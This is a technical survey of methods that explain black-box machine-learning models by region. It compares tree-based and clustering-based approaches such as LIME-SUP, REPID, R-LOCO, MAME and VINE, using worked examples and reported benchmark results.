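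The design may have favoured the tree in two ways. The number of clusters was set to the tree's number of leaves, whereas the original K-LIME searches for the best K. The researchers were also testing their own method against their own version of a competitor's. Neither seems likely to explain a gap of 0.15 or more. They found it "startling" that LIME-SUP fitted better even within each of the K-means clusters. The simple explanation is that a cluster can overlap several of the tree's regions, in which case LIME-SUP describes it with several linear models and K-LIME with only one.

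For linear models on clusters of input features, letting a tree find the regions is the better choice. This result applies less directly to the Volvo method, which clusters hidden activations and so uses information from the network. Its CART trees can also correct a poor grouping with further splits, which a linear model can't do. A direct test of the Volvo method would compare its cluster trees with a single CART tree that has the same total number of leaves, on held-out cases, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Mehdiyev and Fettke ran one.

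Even if the two methods did equally well, clustering could still give shorter rules. Suppose each of the 27 Volvo trees had eight leaves, or 216 in total. No rule would need more than three conditions, whereas a single tree with 216 leaves would have at least eight on its longest path. A manager would have less to read, but because the rule leaves out the conditions that put the incident in its cluster.

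Another way to shorten rules is to put linear models in the tree's leaves. The Wells Fargo group's later method, SLIM, uses models in which each feature has its own effect, possibly a curved one, and features don't interact. According to *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), any remaining misfit must then come from interactions, so the tree uses its splits to capture them. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that SLIM may need fewer splits than a CART surrogate, but fitting models for so many candidate splits can take a long time. The reader also has to understand a small model in every leaf instead of a single number.

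### Splitting on curves instead of scores

Another group of methods keeps CART's search but changes what it measures. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, apply it to ICE curves, which trace how the output for one case would change if one feature varied. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all its curves have the same shape and differ only in height. REPID therefore shifts every curve to a mean of zero, which removes the differences in height, and looks for regions in which the shifted curves lie close together. The quantity to minimise in a region is

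R = Σₖ Σᵢ (cᵢ(gₖ) − c̄(gₖ))²

where cᵢ(gₖ) is the height of the shifted curve for case i when the feature has the value gₖ, and c̄(gₖ) is the average height in the region. REPID tries every threshold on every other feature and keeps the split with the lowest total R.

For x₁ in the sixteen-case example, half of the curves are rising lines and half are falling lines, so their average is flat. Each curve contributes 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 to R, so R is 160. Splitting on x₃ leaves R at 160, while splitting on x₂ reduces it to 0. Like LIME-SUP, REPID finds the right region at once, and it does not assume that the effects are linear.

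Herbinger and colleagues compared the two approaches on a random forest trained on 500 simulated cases, in which the effect of one feature depended strongly on a second and weakly on a third. The tree's first split used the second feature and removed 83.5% of the variation in R. The next two splits used the third feature and removed another 14%. VINE, an earlier method that clusters the ICE curves first, found a sensible division when it started with two clusters but left very different curves in the same group when it started with five. This is only one simulated example, and it mainly shows that the result depends on the number of clusters.

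Their example with real data is a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. On average, the predicted chance of survival falls with age up to about 20 and then flattens. The pattern differs between REPID's regions, which depend on sex, passenger class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance drops steeply between infancy and the twenties, while for women in the upper and middle classes it is high at every age. The regions account for 64% of the variation between the curves, so 36% remains within them.

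REPID produces a separate set of regions for each feature of interest, so an analyst who asks about ten features may get ten different sets of regions for the same data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) removes this limitation with a method called GADGET. It adds up R over all the features of interest and chooses the split that lowers the sum, so all of them share one set of regions. GADGET can also use other measures of a feature's effect, including Shapley values.

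One of their illustrations is nearly the same as the worked example. The outcome is 3x₁ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ otherwise, plus x₃ and some noise. The black box is a small neural network trained on 500 cases. GADGET made a single split, at x₃ ≈ 0, after which the curves in each region nearly coincided. They also prove that GADGET eventually removes all the interactions of the chosen features if it can split on every feature involved. This can take a great many regions, and they advise stopping much earlier in practice.

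Greedy search can still fail here, but only with a more complicated black box. If the output is x₁ · sign(x₂) · sign(x₄), the curves for x₁ rise when x₂ and x₄ have the same sign and fall otherwise. Splitting on either x₂ or x₄ alone leaves as many rising as falling curves on each side. REPID and GADGET would then have the same problem that CART had with two features.

### Splitting where explanations disagree

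An analyst can also look for regions in which different explanation methods give the same answer. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that three common methods disagree because they treat interactions differently. In the worked example, the case x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 has an output of 2, while the average is 0. Partial dependence ignores interactions, so it gives both features a score of 0. Shapley values split the interaction equally and give each feature 1. Permutation importance, which measures the effect of replacing a feature with random values, credits the whole interaction to each feature and gives both 2. If the comparison includes only cases with x₂ = 1, all three methods give x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0.

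Their method, FD-Trees, grows a tree whose splits reduce this disagreement as much as possible. They tested it on 60 random forests and gradient boosting models trained on six public data sets, with trees of depth one to three. They compared it with two baselines, trees with random splits and CART trees fitted to the black box's outputs. Even the random trees reduced the disagreement, because scores tend to be smaller when the comparison group is narrower, and small scores can't differ by much. FD-Trees reduced it significantly more than either baseline, even though CART produced by far the smallest scores.

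That result matters for any method that ends in a CART surrogate. CART groups cases with similar scores, even if the black box computes those scores differently. In the worked example, the cases (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both have an output of 2, but raising x₁ would increase one output and decrease the other. A leaf that contains both can have perfect fidelity and still mislead someone who wants to know what would change the score. Laberge and colleagues measured disagreement, not fidelity, so their experiment doesn't show that CART is a poor surrogate. They left K-means regions for future work.

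On hourly bike rental data, every FD-Tree split first on whether the day was a working day. On census records, every FD-Tree for a random forest that predicts high incomes first separated married from unmarried people. Both splits are easy to state and to check against common sense. K-means would make them only if working days or married people also differed clearly from the rest in the other features.

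In Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, members of both research groups combine these methods in one framework. They show that REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees, along with methods that cluster curves or Shapley values, all reduce some form of disagreement between explanations. GRANITE also covers disagreement that arises when features are correlated, because some methods then evaluate the black box on combinations of values that never occur together. For bike rentals, they report how much of the disagreement between ICE curves and their average remains on test data:

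| Black box | No split | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 100% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 100% | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 30% | 11% | 4% |

These large reductions don't prove that the black box has distinct regions. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of x₁ then changes smoothly with x₂, but a split at x₂ = 0 would still reduce the disagreement to 25%. Halving each region would reduce it to about 6%, and halving again to about 2%. Bike rentals do differ sharply between working days and weekends, so the first split there is probably real, but the percentages alone couldn't establish that. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes may require many regions. GRANITE can keep the number of regions down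 by leaving interactions between pairs of features in place and removing only the more complicated ones.

All these trees only locate the regions, so to explain a score, the analyst still has to add a plot, a set of attributions or a surrogate for each region. One could fit a small CART tree in each leaf of an FD-Tree, which would be the Volvo method with the FD-Tree in place of K-means. Each explanation would then include a readable description of its region, but the rules would be longer.

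### Clustering the trees of a forest

Dividing a problem among several models often improves the fit however one divides it, so testing whether clustering adds anything also requires a control. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) included a control for this effect. They cluster the trees in a random forest instead of the data, treating two trees as similar if they split on the same features at similar depths. For each cluster, an algorithm builds one new tree from splits that occur in the forest, and the surrogate is the average of the new trees.

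They built surrogates of one to ten trees from forests of 500, grouping the forest's trees either by similarity or at random. In 100 repetitions of two simulations, grouping by similarity generally brought the surrogate's outputs closer to the forest's. On public benchmark data it often did so too, but its effect on accuracy and on the stability of the predictions was less consistent. Measuring similarity by the trees' predictions worked about as well as measuring it by their splits. The random groups were all about the same size while the others were not, so some of the difference could come from group size. The comparison also excludes five of the 19 benchmark data sets because building the new trees took more than 15 hours.

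The result is weak evidence about clustering cases. Every case in Kronziel and colleagues' surrogate passes through all the trees and its score is their average, so there are no regions and no single rule to read. Each Volvo incident, by contrast, gets its explanation from one tree. Mehdiyev and Fettke could easily run the same control, though, by assigning their incidents at random to 27 groups of the same sizes as the clusters, fitting the same kind of tree in each group, and comparing R² on held-out incidents. If the random groups did nearly as well, clustering would be adding little to the fidelity of the explanations.

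## What should be clustered: inputs, hidden activations or explanations?

K-means puts two cases together when the numbers that describe them are close, so its clusters depend on which numbers the analyst chooses. K-LIME uses the original features, and the Volvo study used a network's hidden activations. Other methods explain each case separately and then cluster the explanations, so that cases are grouped if the black box computed their outputs in a similar way.

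### Near neighbours with different reasons

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use a test function that makes the difference easy to see. It has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is above zero. Suppose that cases A and B differ only in x₆, which is −0.1 for A and 0.1 for B. Their outputs are 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4:

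| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, inputs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B, inputs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.20 |
| B, Shapley values | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, leave-one-out importances | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B, leave-one-out importances | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 |

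A leave-one-out importance is the squared change in the output when one feature becomes unknown. Without x₁, for example, the best guess for A is 0.4, so the importance of x₁ is (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04.

An analyst who clusters the inputs will probably put A and B together, although their outputs are sums of different features. Both kinds of explanation keep them further apart, but Shapley values separate them less clearly. The value of x₃ doesn't affect A's output, yet x₃ scores 0.20, higher than the 0.15 for x₁. It gets this score because it comes before x₆ in half of the orders that Shapley values average over, and until x₆ is known, x₃ could still matter. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a fundamental flaw. The score is defensible for someone who wants to compare A with all other cases, but misleading for someone who wants to know which features A's output depends on.

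The options differ in what they require and in what they can miss:

| What the analyst clusters | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The data alone | Whether the black box uses a feature |
| Hidden activations | Access to the inside of a neural network | How much each activation affects the output |
| Shapley values | A black box that can be run on new inputs | Opposite effects that give equal scores |
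| Leave-one-out importances | Recorded inputs and outputs, plus an extra model per feature | The direction of an effect |
| Local linear trends | Recorded inputs and outputs | Effects that cancel out on average |

Hidden activations can leave out features that the network has learned to ignore. But K-means gives every activation the same weight, while the network's output layer may multiply one activation by 5 and another by 0.01. Two cases can therefore end up in different clusters because of an activation that hardly affects the score. Amoukou and Brunel's experiments do not include activations, so they don't show whether the choice made in the Volvo study was good.

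### Clustering Shapley values

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) proposed clustering Shapley values, which they called "supervised clustering". Their main reason was that Shapley values are all in the units of the model's output, so they need no rescaling. A feature that the model ignores also has a Shapley value of zero, however much the feature varies, so it can't affect the clustering.

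They tried this on 2,000 people from a census data set, with a gradient boosting model that predicted whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year. To measure the quality of the groups, they replaced the model's output for each person with the group's mean and tracked R² as the groups merged. Grouping by Shapley values kept R² higher than grouping by an older attribution method for trees. But R² is a weak test of whether the model has the same reasons for its outputs within a group. A person's Shapley values add up to the model's output for that person minus its average output, so people with similar Shapley values must have similar outputs. Clustering the outputs directly would do even better on this measure, without using any information about the reasons for them.

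Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, simulated data in which the reasons for each case's class were known. Apart from some noise, cases belonged to one class if their first two features were both positive, to a second if both were negative, and to a third if the signs differed. The raw data had no visible clusters, but the Shapley values formed four, one for each combination of signs, which separated the two ways of belonging to the third class. A CART tree could make the same four groups by splitting each of the two features at zero, so the simulation shows that clustering Shapley values has an advantage over clustering inputs but not over trees.

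They also applied the method to 2,422 people in an Alzheimer's study. In the raw data, the healthy participants formed two groups, which differed in how many copies they had of a gene variant linked to the disease. Both groups fell into one Shapley cluster, apparently because the gene contributed similarly to the model's predictions in both. Among the Alzheimer's patients, two clusters had almost the same average prediction but different scores. An interview-based dementia rating contributed 1.91 in one cluster and 0.57 in the other, while a short test of mental abilities contributed 0.22 and 1.21. These scores describe which test the model relied on, and both tests measure cognitive decline, so Lin and Fukuyama go well beyond the evidence when they suggest that the best treatment may differ between the clusters.

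In their follow-up, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained a decision tree, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on simulated data and on Alzheimer's data. All three produced the same four main clusters in the simulation. On the Alzheimer's data, their accuracies were similar (92%, 93% and 91%), but their clusters differed. The tree's clusters matched its leaves, gradient boosting gave several subgroups within each diagnosis, and the network gave a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. The network used only the data from the 737 people with complete records, which could explain part of the difference. Clusters should depend on the model when the aim is to explain it, but that dependence is a serious problem when the aim is to find types of patient.

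Shapley values work poorly for clustering images. In the same study, a network recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clusters of their own. Each Shapley value belongs to one pixel, and the same pen stroke rarely covers the same pixels in two images. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), which corrects predicted probabilities within groups, avoids this problem. It uses Shapley values as one representation, but for image and text classifiers it clusters activations from the last layers.

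### R-LOCO: clustering by what each case loses

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, clusters leave-one-out importances. The name stands for Regional Leave Out COvariates, "covariates" being another word for features. It works as follows:

1. Train a model f₀ on all the features and, for each feature j, a model f₋ⱼ on all the features except j.
2. For each case, calculate how much the squared error grows without feature j:

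 Δⱼ = [(y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f₀(x))²] / σ²

Here y is the recorded output and σ² is the variance of the outputs. The values Δ₁ to Δₚ, one for each of the p features, form the case's importance vector.
3. Cluster the cases by their importance vectors. The default algorithm is affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters automatically, but K-means also works.
4. Average the importance vectors in each cluster and use the result to explain every case in it.
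5. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance to it, measured in the original features.

Because the method trains its own models, it needs only a table of inputs and outputs. It never runs the black box on new inputs, so it can explain a model the analyst can't access.

The last step has two weaknesses. The formula as printed uses total rather than average distance, which favours small clusters. Suppose a new case is at distance 1 from each of ten cases in one cluster and at distance 3 from both cases in another. The totals are 10 and 6, so the case joins the cluster that is three times as far away. Using the average would fix this, but the second weakness would remain, because cases with similar importances can lie far apart in the original features. A cluster in which x₁ is very important may contain cases with x₁ near −1 and near 1, while a cluster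 in which it is unimportant has x₁ near 0. A new case with x₁ = 0.9 is at an average distance of 1.0 from the first cluster and 0.9 from the second, so the average would put it in the wrong cluster.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one true region, the explanation depends only on the formula for that region. If some of the cluster's cases come from other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share, so the main task is finding good clusters.

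### How well it finds the important features

They tested this on three functions with known answers. The first is the function above. In the second, the output is x₁ + x₂² + √|x₃| or x₄ + x₅² + √|x₆|, depending on the sign of x₁₀. The third adds two products of features. The first product uses x₁ and x₂ or x₄ and x₅, depending on x₃, and the second uses x₆ and x₇ or x₉ and x₁₀, depending on x₈. If k features matter for a case, the score is the share of them among the method's top k. It excludes the features that define the regions. The results combine 50 runs:

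| Method | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering importances | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| R-LOCO, regions made by a tree | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| One set of importances for all cases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
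| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The method makes almost no errors when it is given the true regions, so most of the errors in the other versions come from the grouping. Clustering importances is clearly better than clustering inputs on the first two functions, but on the third the gap is only 0.02. When K-means replaced affinity propagation, clustering importances did slightly worse than clustering inputs on the third function, scoring between 0.57 and 0.64 depending on the number of clusters.

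The tree's low scores are surprising. The tree is built to find regions in which the importance vectors vary little, and on the first function a split on x₆ reduces that variation far more than any other split. It should therefore find the right regions immediately and score close to 1.00. Amoukou and Brunel do not explain why it scored only 0.90, so these scores are weak evidence against using a tree to find the regions.

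### Would K-means find x₆ from the inputs?

Amoukou and Brunel's theory and experiment give different results for K-means clustering on the inputs of the first function. In the theory, K-means recovers the sign of x₆. They calculate that the centroid of each true region is 0 on every feature except x₆, where it is −0.5 for one region and 0.5 for the other. Assigning each case to the nearer centroid therefore splits the cases by the sign of x₆ alone.

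However, K-means looks for the split with the lowest within-cluster sum of squares, without using the true regions. Because all six features have the same distribution, splitting any one of them at zero lowers the average squared distance to the centroid from 2 to 1.75. K-means therefore does not favor x₆ over the other five features, including x₅, which has no effect on the output.

The experiment is consistent with this account. To describe the clusters, they fitted a decision tree to the cluster labels. For the clusters of inputs, the tree splits first on x₅ at −0.01, then on x₂ at zero on one side and x₆ at 0.05 on the other. They attribute the failure to noise from the features the function uses, but the symmetry between the features is enough to explain it.

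They take the same shortcut in arguing for clustering importances. The true regions have the centroids (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓) and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓), and every case is closer to the centroid of its own region. K-means would therefore keep the correct grouping if it found it, but it might not, since splitting the cases by whether x₆ has a large or small importance would give a somewhat lower sum of squares. The experiment is more convincing than the theory, since K-means with two clusters found 98% of the important features.

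The tree for R-LOCO's clusters splits first on x₆, at 0.00. Amoukou and Brunel take this as a sign that the method found the true regions, but three of the tree's four leaves have the same cluster label. The fourth leaf, for cases with x₆ above zero and x₄ at or below −0.56, covers about 11% of cases. The other 89% get the same label on both sides of the x₆ split, so the labels do not separate x₁ + x₂ from x₃ + x₄. Affinity propagation may have produced many clusters, in which case such a small tree could show only the most common one in each leaf. The high score of 0.97 suggests that the clusters were much better than the tree's description of them.

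### When importances hide the regions

Amoukou and Brunel also show that their method fails on the function x₂ · sign(x₁). This is x₁ · sign(x₂), the function on which CART had no basis for its first split, with the two features swapped. When either feature is missing, the best guess is 0, so both features have an importance of x₂² whether x₁ is positive or negative. Squaring removes the sign, which is the only difference between the two regions.

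To fix this, they add the signed changes, f − f₋ⱼ, to the importance vector. These equal x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, so two cases with the same x₂ but opposite signs of x₁ now get different vectors. They conclude that a clustering algorithm can easily separate the regions. That would be true if x₂ were always positive, but in their example x₂ must take both signs for the best guess to be 0. The cases x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ = −1, x₂ = −0.5 both have an output of 0.5 and get the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5). Because the signed changes equal the output, clustering them groups cases with similar outputs, whichever region they come from.

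Shapley values have the same problem, because each feature gets half the output. LIME-SUP-D, which fits a tree to slopes, would still find the regions.

### Results on real data

The true regions are unknown in real data, so Amoukou and Brunel zeroed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much a model's error grew. They used gradient boosting models on two public data sets, Diabetes and California. On Diabetes, R-LOCO did best and FD-Trees came second. On California, R-LOCO was best at picking the top three features, but FD-Trees did slightly better when more features were zeroed. R-LOCO was also better at identifying features that could be removed with little harm.

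Clustering Shapley values and averaging them in each cluster did no better on the Diabetes dataset than using each case's own Shapley values. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values contain too little information to identify the regions. Part of the reason may be that positive and negative values cancel when averaged. In Amoukou and Brunel's first test function, every feature's Shapley values average to zero in both regions, so the two correct clusters would have the same centroid and K-means could not separate them.

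The test favours R-LOCO because it measures how much the error grows when features are removed, which is nearly what R-LOCO calculates. Setting a feature to zero can also create impossible cases, such as a patient with a blood pressure of zero. The results are encouraging but not decisive, because they cover only two data sets. R-LOCO does most of its computation in advance. On the California data, it took 34 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to produce the explanations, compared with 21 seconds for Shapley values.

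### Grouping by local trend

*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) groups cases by local slopes, but it looks at one feature at a time. It plots the black box's outputs against each feature and fits a short line around every point. Two points count as similar if their lines are similar, their feature values are close, and they have about the same number of neighbours. A method related to K-means then divides each feature's range into segments with a roughly linear trend. To explain a case, it collects the training cases that share the case's segment on every feature and fits one linear model to them.

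The tests of MASALA used a gradient boosting model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines and a neural network that predicts the temperature at Heathrow Airport. For 20 cases from each data set, they compared the output of MASALA's linear model with that of the black box. On the engine data, the average difference was 35.9 for MASALA, 67.0 for the best setting of LIME, and 60.5 for the best setting of CHILLI, a variant of LIME. On the weather data, MASALA's average difference was 0.50, and LIME and CHILLI both had smaller differences when they used a very small neighbourhood. MASALA also gave the same explanation every time, because its clustering is not random.

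MASALA treats each feature separately, so it can miss interactions between features. For x₂ · sign(x₁), a plot of the outputs against x₂ shows a rising and a falling line that cross at zero. A line fitted around any point averages the two and is nearly flat, so MASALA would miss both regions. It may also find too few cases that share the same combination of segments. The engine data have 24 features, and with only two segments per feature there would be almost 17 million combinations for fewer than 46,000 training cases. Correlated features make some combinations far more common than others, but a case with unusual readings could share its combination with few other cases or none.

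### Merging explanations without losing the model

Once an analyst has grouped the explanations, each group still needs a single explanation. The obvious choice is the average or median of its members' explanations, but nothing guarantees that the result still matches the black box. MAME, a method from IBM Research, addresses this by merging explanations and checking them against the black box at the same time. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, give each case i a linear model with coefficients θᵢ and minimise the sum of three terms. The first is the misfit between each linear model and the black box near its case, and the second penalises models that use many features. The third is

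β Σ wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

which penalises differences between the explanations of cases i and j. The weight wᵢⱼ states how strongly the analyst expects the two explanations to agree. When β is 0, every case has its own explanation, much as in LIME. As β grows, explanations merge into larger and larger groups until a single one covers all the data. The result is a tree of explanations, and the reader can choose how much detail to look at.

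For comparison, "Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations" (MAME) also merged finished LIME explanations without checking them against the black box again. On five data sets, MAME's own explanations tracked changes in the black box's output only slightly better than these merged ones, with 2% lower error for random forests and 8% lower error for neural networks.

The difference was much larger in a test with people. Thirty data scientists, ten per method, saw explanations of four groups of loan applicants. Each then matched ten new applications to the groups and guessed the model's predicted chance of repayment. The mean squared error of the guesses was 0.033 with MAME and 0.109 with the merged LIME explanations, which correspond to typical misses of about 18 and 33 percentage points. On average, MAME's users picked the right group for 7.5 of the ten applications, while users of the merged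 LIME explanations did so for only 0.7. Random guessing would give 2.5, so the merged LIME explanations misled their users.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) selects local explanations instead of averaging them. It starts with a large set and keeps a few that together match the black box closely on as many cases as possible. The reader therefore sees only explanations that the original method produced for real cases.

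*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Shapley values and LIME draw on the black box's behaviour outside the group being explained. Even a faithful average of a group's explanations can therefore reflect cases outside it, and two models that behave identically within the group can get different explanations. CohEx recalculates the explanations using only the group's own cases, forms new groups from them, and repeats this until the groups stop improving. In the first test function, this would remove the stray scores. Among cases with x₆ below zero, the output is always x₁ + x₂, so A's Shapley values would become 0.2 and 0.4 for those two features and 0 for the rest.

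On the bike rental data, Meng and colleagues formed four groups with each method. They measured how far the explanations varied within a group, how much a group's explanation changed when they replaced some of the model's outputs elsewhere with random ones, and how well the groups from repeated runs agreed:

| Method | Variation within groups | Change caused from outside | Agreement between runs |
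|---|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |
| The same clustering without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID, adapted to Shapley values | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |

Recalculation clearly keeps out most of the influence from other cases, as designed. The lower variation is less impressive, because narrower comparison groups tend to shrink Shapley values anyway. However, CohEx forms rather different groups each time it runs, whereas REPID's tree always makes the same ones. CohEx also assigns cases to groups by their distance from central cases, so the groups have no readable rule. Meng and colleagues suggest that future versions could allow only groups that a rule can describe.

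## How can a reader tell which cases a region covers?

Mehdiyev and Fettke's rule for incident 18 holds only in cluster 7. They do not describe this cluster, so a manager cannot tell from the rule alone whether it applies to a new incident.

The boundaries that K-means draws are hard to put into words. Multiplying out the squared distances shows that a case x is closer to the centroid μⱼ than to μₗ if

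2(μₗ − μⱼ) · x < ‖μₗ‖² − ‖μⱼ‖²

which compares a weighted sum of all the features with a constant. With two features and centroids at (1, 2) and (5, 4), a case belongs to the first cluster if 2x₁ + x₂ < 9. A cluster may need up to K − 1 such conditions, as Gupta, Pittu and colleagues note in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023), and each can involve every feature. For 27 clusters and 20 features, that means up to 26 conditions with 20 terms each.

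In the Volvo study, the clusters are defined by hidden activations rather than by original features such as waiting times and impact levels. Each activation can depend nonlinearly on all the original features, so a cluster plotted against those features can have curved borders or consist of several separate pieces.

### A second tree for the cluster labels

An analyst can describe which cases each cluster covers by fitting another tree, with the original features as inputs and the cluster labels as the target. One tree can cover all the clusters, or each cluster can have a small tree that separates its members from all other cases. A single tree for 27 clusters needs at least 27 leaves, so its longest path has at least five conditions. The manager would have to read the conditions for cluster 7 as well as the four in the rule.

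The usual measure of such a tree is its accuracy, according to Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Evidential Clustering*. For a small cluster, accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose that 56 of 1,500 incidents belong to cluster 7, and compare four possible descriptions of it:

| Description | Members covered | Others covered | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
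| Empty | 0 | 0 | 96.3% | undefined | 0% |
| Too wide | 50 | 75 | 94.6% | 40% | 89% |
| Too narrow | 20 | 0 | 97.6% | 100% | 36% |
| Close | 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 91% | 89% |

Recall is the share of the cluster that the description covers. All four descriptions have an accuracy above 94%, even the one that covers nothing. The description that is too wide has a precision of only 40%, so 60% of the incidents that meet it come from other clusters. The analyst never fitted cluster 7's tree to those incidents, so its R² of 0.908 doesn't measure how well the tree fits them. One safeguard is to recalculate R² on all the cases that meet the description, whichever cluster they belong to.

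*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) reports how much of a cluster each description misses and how many outsiders it includes. One cluster in a set of census records consists mostly of people aged 16 to 35 with an education between middle school and a bachelor's degree. That description covers 92% of the cluster, and 4% of the people who fit it belong to other clusters. Cluster-Explorer searches for short combinations of conditions that are common in a cluster and discards those that fit too many outsiders. It needs only the original data and the cluster labels, so it would also work for clusters of hidden activations. In tests on 98 clusterings, it gave better descriptions than four existing approaches and took less time.

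A rule is more useful for telling which cases a region covers than a ranking of the features that matter most for membership. Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, planted known patterns in 120 simulated clusters, such as two features that are both high or two that rise together. They trained random forests to recognise the clusters and ranked the features by importance. On average, 88% to 100% of a pattern's features ranked at the top, depending on the pattern. But the ranking did not show whether those features were high, low or correlated, which a reader needs to know to place a new case.

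### VINE: one split per cluster

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) includes a step that describes each cluster. It takes one feature at a time, computes the ICE curve of every case, and uses agglomerative clustering to group cases whose curves have similar slopes. Grouping the curves by height gave visibly poor results. For each cluster, VINE then fits a tree with a single split to separate the cluster's members from all other cases.

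VINE merges two clusters if their descriptions use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by at most 5% of the feature's range. But the printed formula leaves out the absolute value, so taken literally it would also merge "weight ≤ 3" with "weight ≤ 9".

On hourly bike rental data, the average curve for the hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a cluster with much flatter peaks and described it as non-working days. A readable description can also expose a mistake. An early version of VINE singled out spring cases with unusually low predictions for July to December. No spring day falls in those months, so the curves showed the model's output for impossible dates.

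Britton tested VINE on gradient boosting models for three data sets. One test checked whether a single split could convincingly describe any group, even a random one. For each feature, Britton fitted the same kind of tree to VINE's five clusters and to five random groups. The descriptions of the clusters were far more accurate. This test is easy to pass because random groups have nothing in common to describe, and clusters of the inputs would probably pass it too.

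Another test checked whether the descriptions used the right features. If the effect of temperature depends on the hour, a cluster of temperature curves should have a description that involves the hour. Britton ranked the possible partners of each feature by the H-statistic, a standard measure of how strongly two features interact, and counted how often VINE's descriptions used one of the top three:

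| Data | Cases | Features | Descriptions using a top-three feature | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | 60.5% | 30.0% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 64.2% | 23.1% |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 11 | 65.7% | 27.3% |

VINE's descriptions used a feature with a strong interaction at least twice as often as expected by chance. More than a third still used a feature with a weaker interaction, but some of these may be correct because an interaction can be strong in only a narrow range.

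Britton also simulated a reader who predicts the black box's output by taking one value from each feature's plot and adding them up. On all three data sets, these predictions were closer to the black box's output with VINE's curves than with ordinary partial dependence plots. But the simulated reader had to average the curves when a case met several descriptions, and use the overall curve when it met none.

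Herbinger and colleagues argue that VINE's rules often overlap, and are therefore difficult to interpret, because each cluster has its own one-split tree. Suppose three clusters are described as "not a working day", "warmer than 20 degrees" and "before 9 a.m." An early hour on a warm Sunday fits all three, so the reader cannot tell which curve applies. REPID avoids this problem by finding its regions with a single tree, in which every case reaches exactly one leaf.

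A single split also cannot describe a cluster in the middle of a feature's range. If a cluster consists of the six hours from 10 to 15, the best single split is "hour 10 or later", which covers 14 hours of the day. If every hour has the same number of cases, its precision is 43%. An ordinary tree needs two splits to isolate the middle. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) allows more than two branches at each node, so one node can separate a middle range from both ends.

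### Making the clusters fit a tree

An analyst can change the clusters so that a tree describes them exactly, instead of describing finished clusters imperfectly. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) look for a tree with K leaves, one per cluster, that has the lowest possible within-cluster sum of squares.

They show that fitting an ordinary classification tree to K-means labels can fail badly. Their example has two dense clusters of 500 points each, around (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A third cluster has only two points, at (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is large. CART first separates the two dense clusters, and this split also separates the two distant points. With only three leaves, one distant point must share a leaf with a dense cluster. If v is 100, the tree's sum of squares is about 9,980, compared with 8 for the K-means clusters, ignoring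 the small spread within the dense clusters. Yet the tree mislabels only one of the 1,002 points, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

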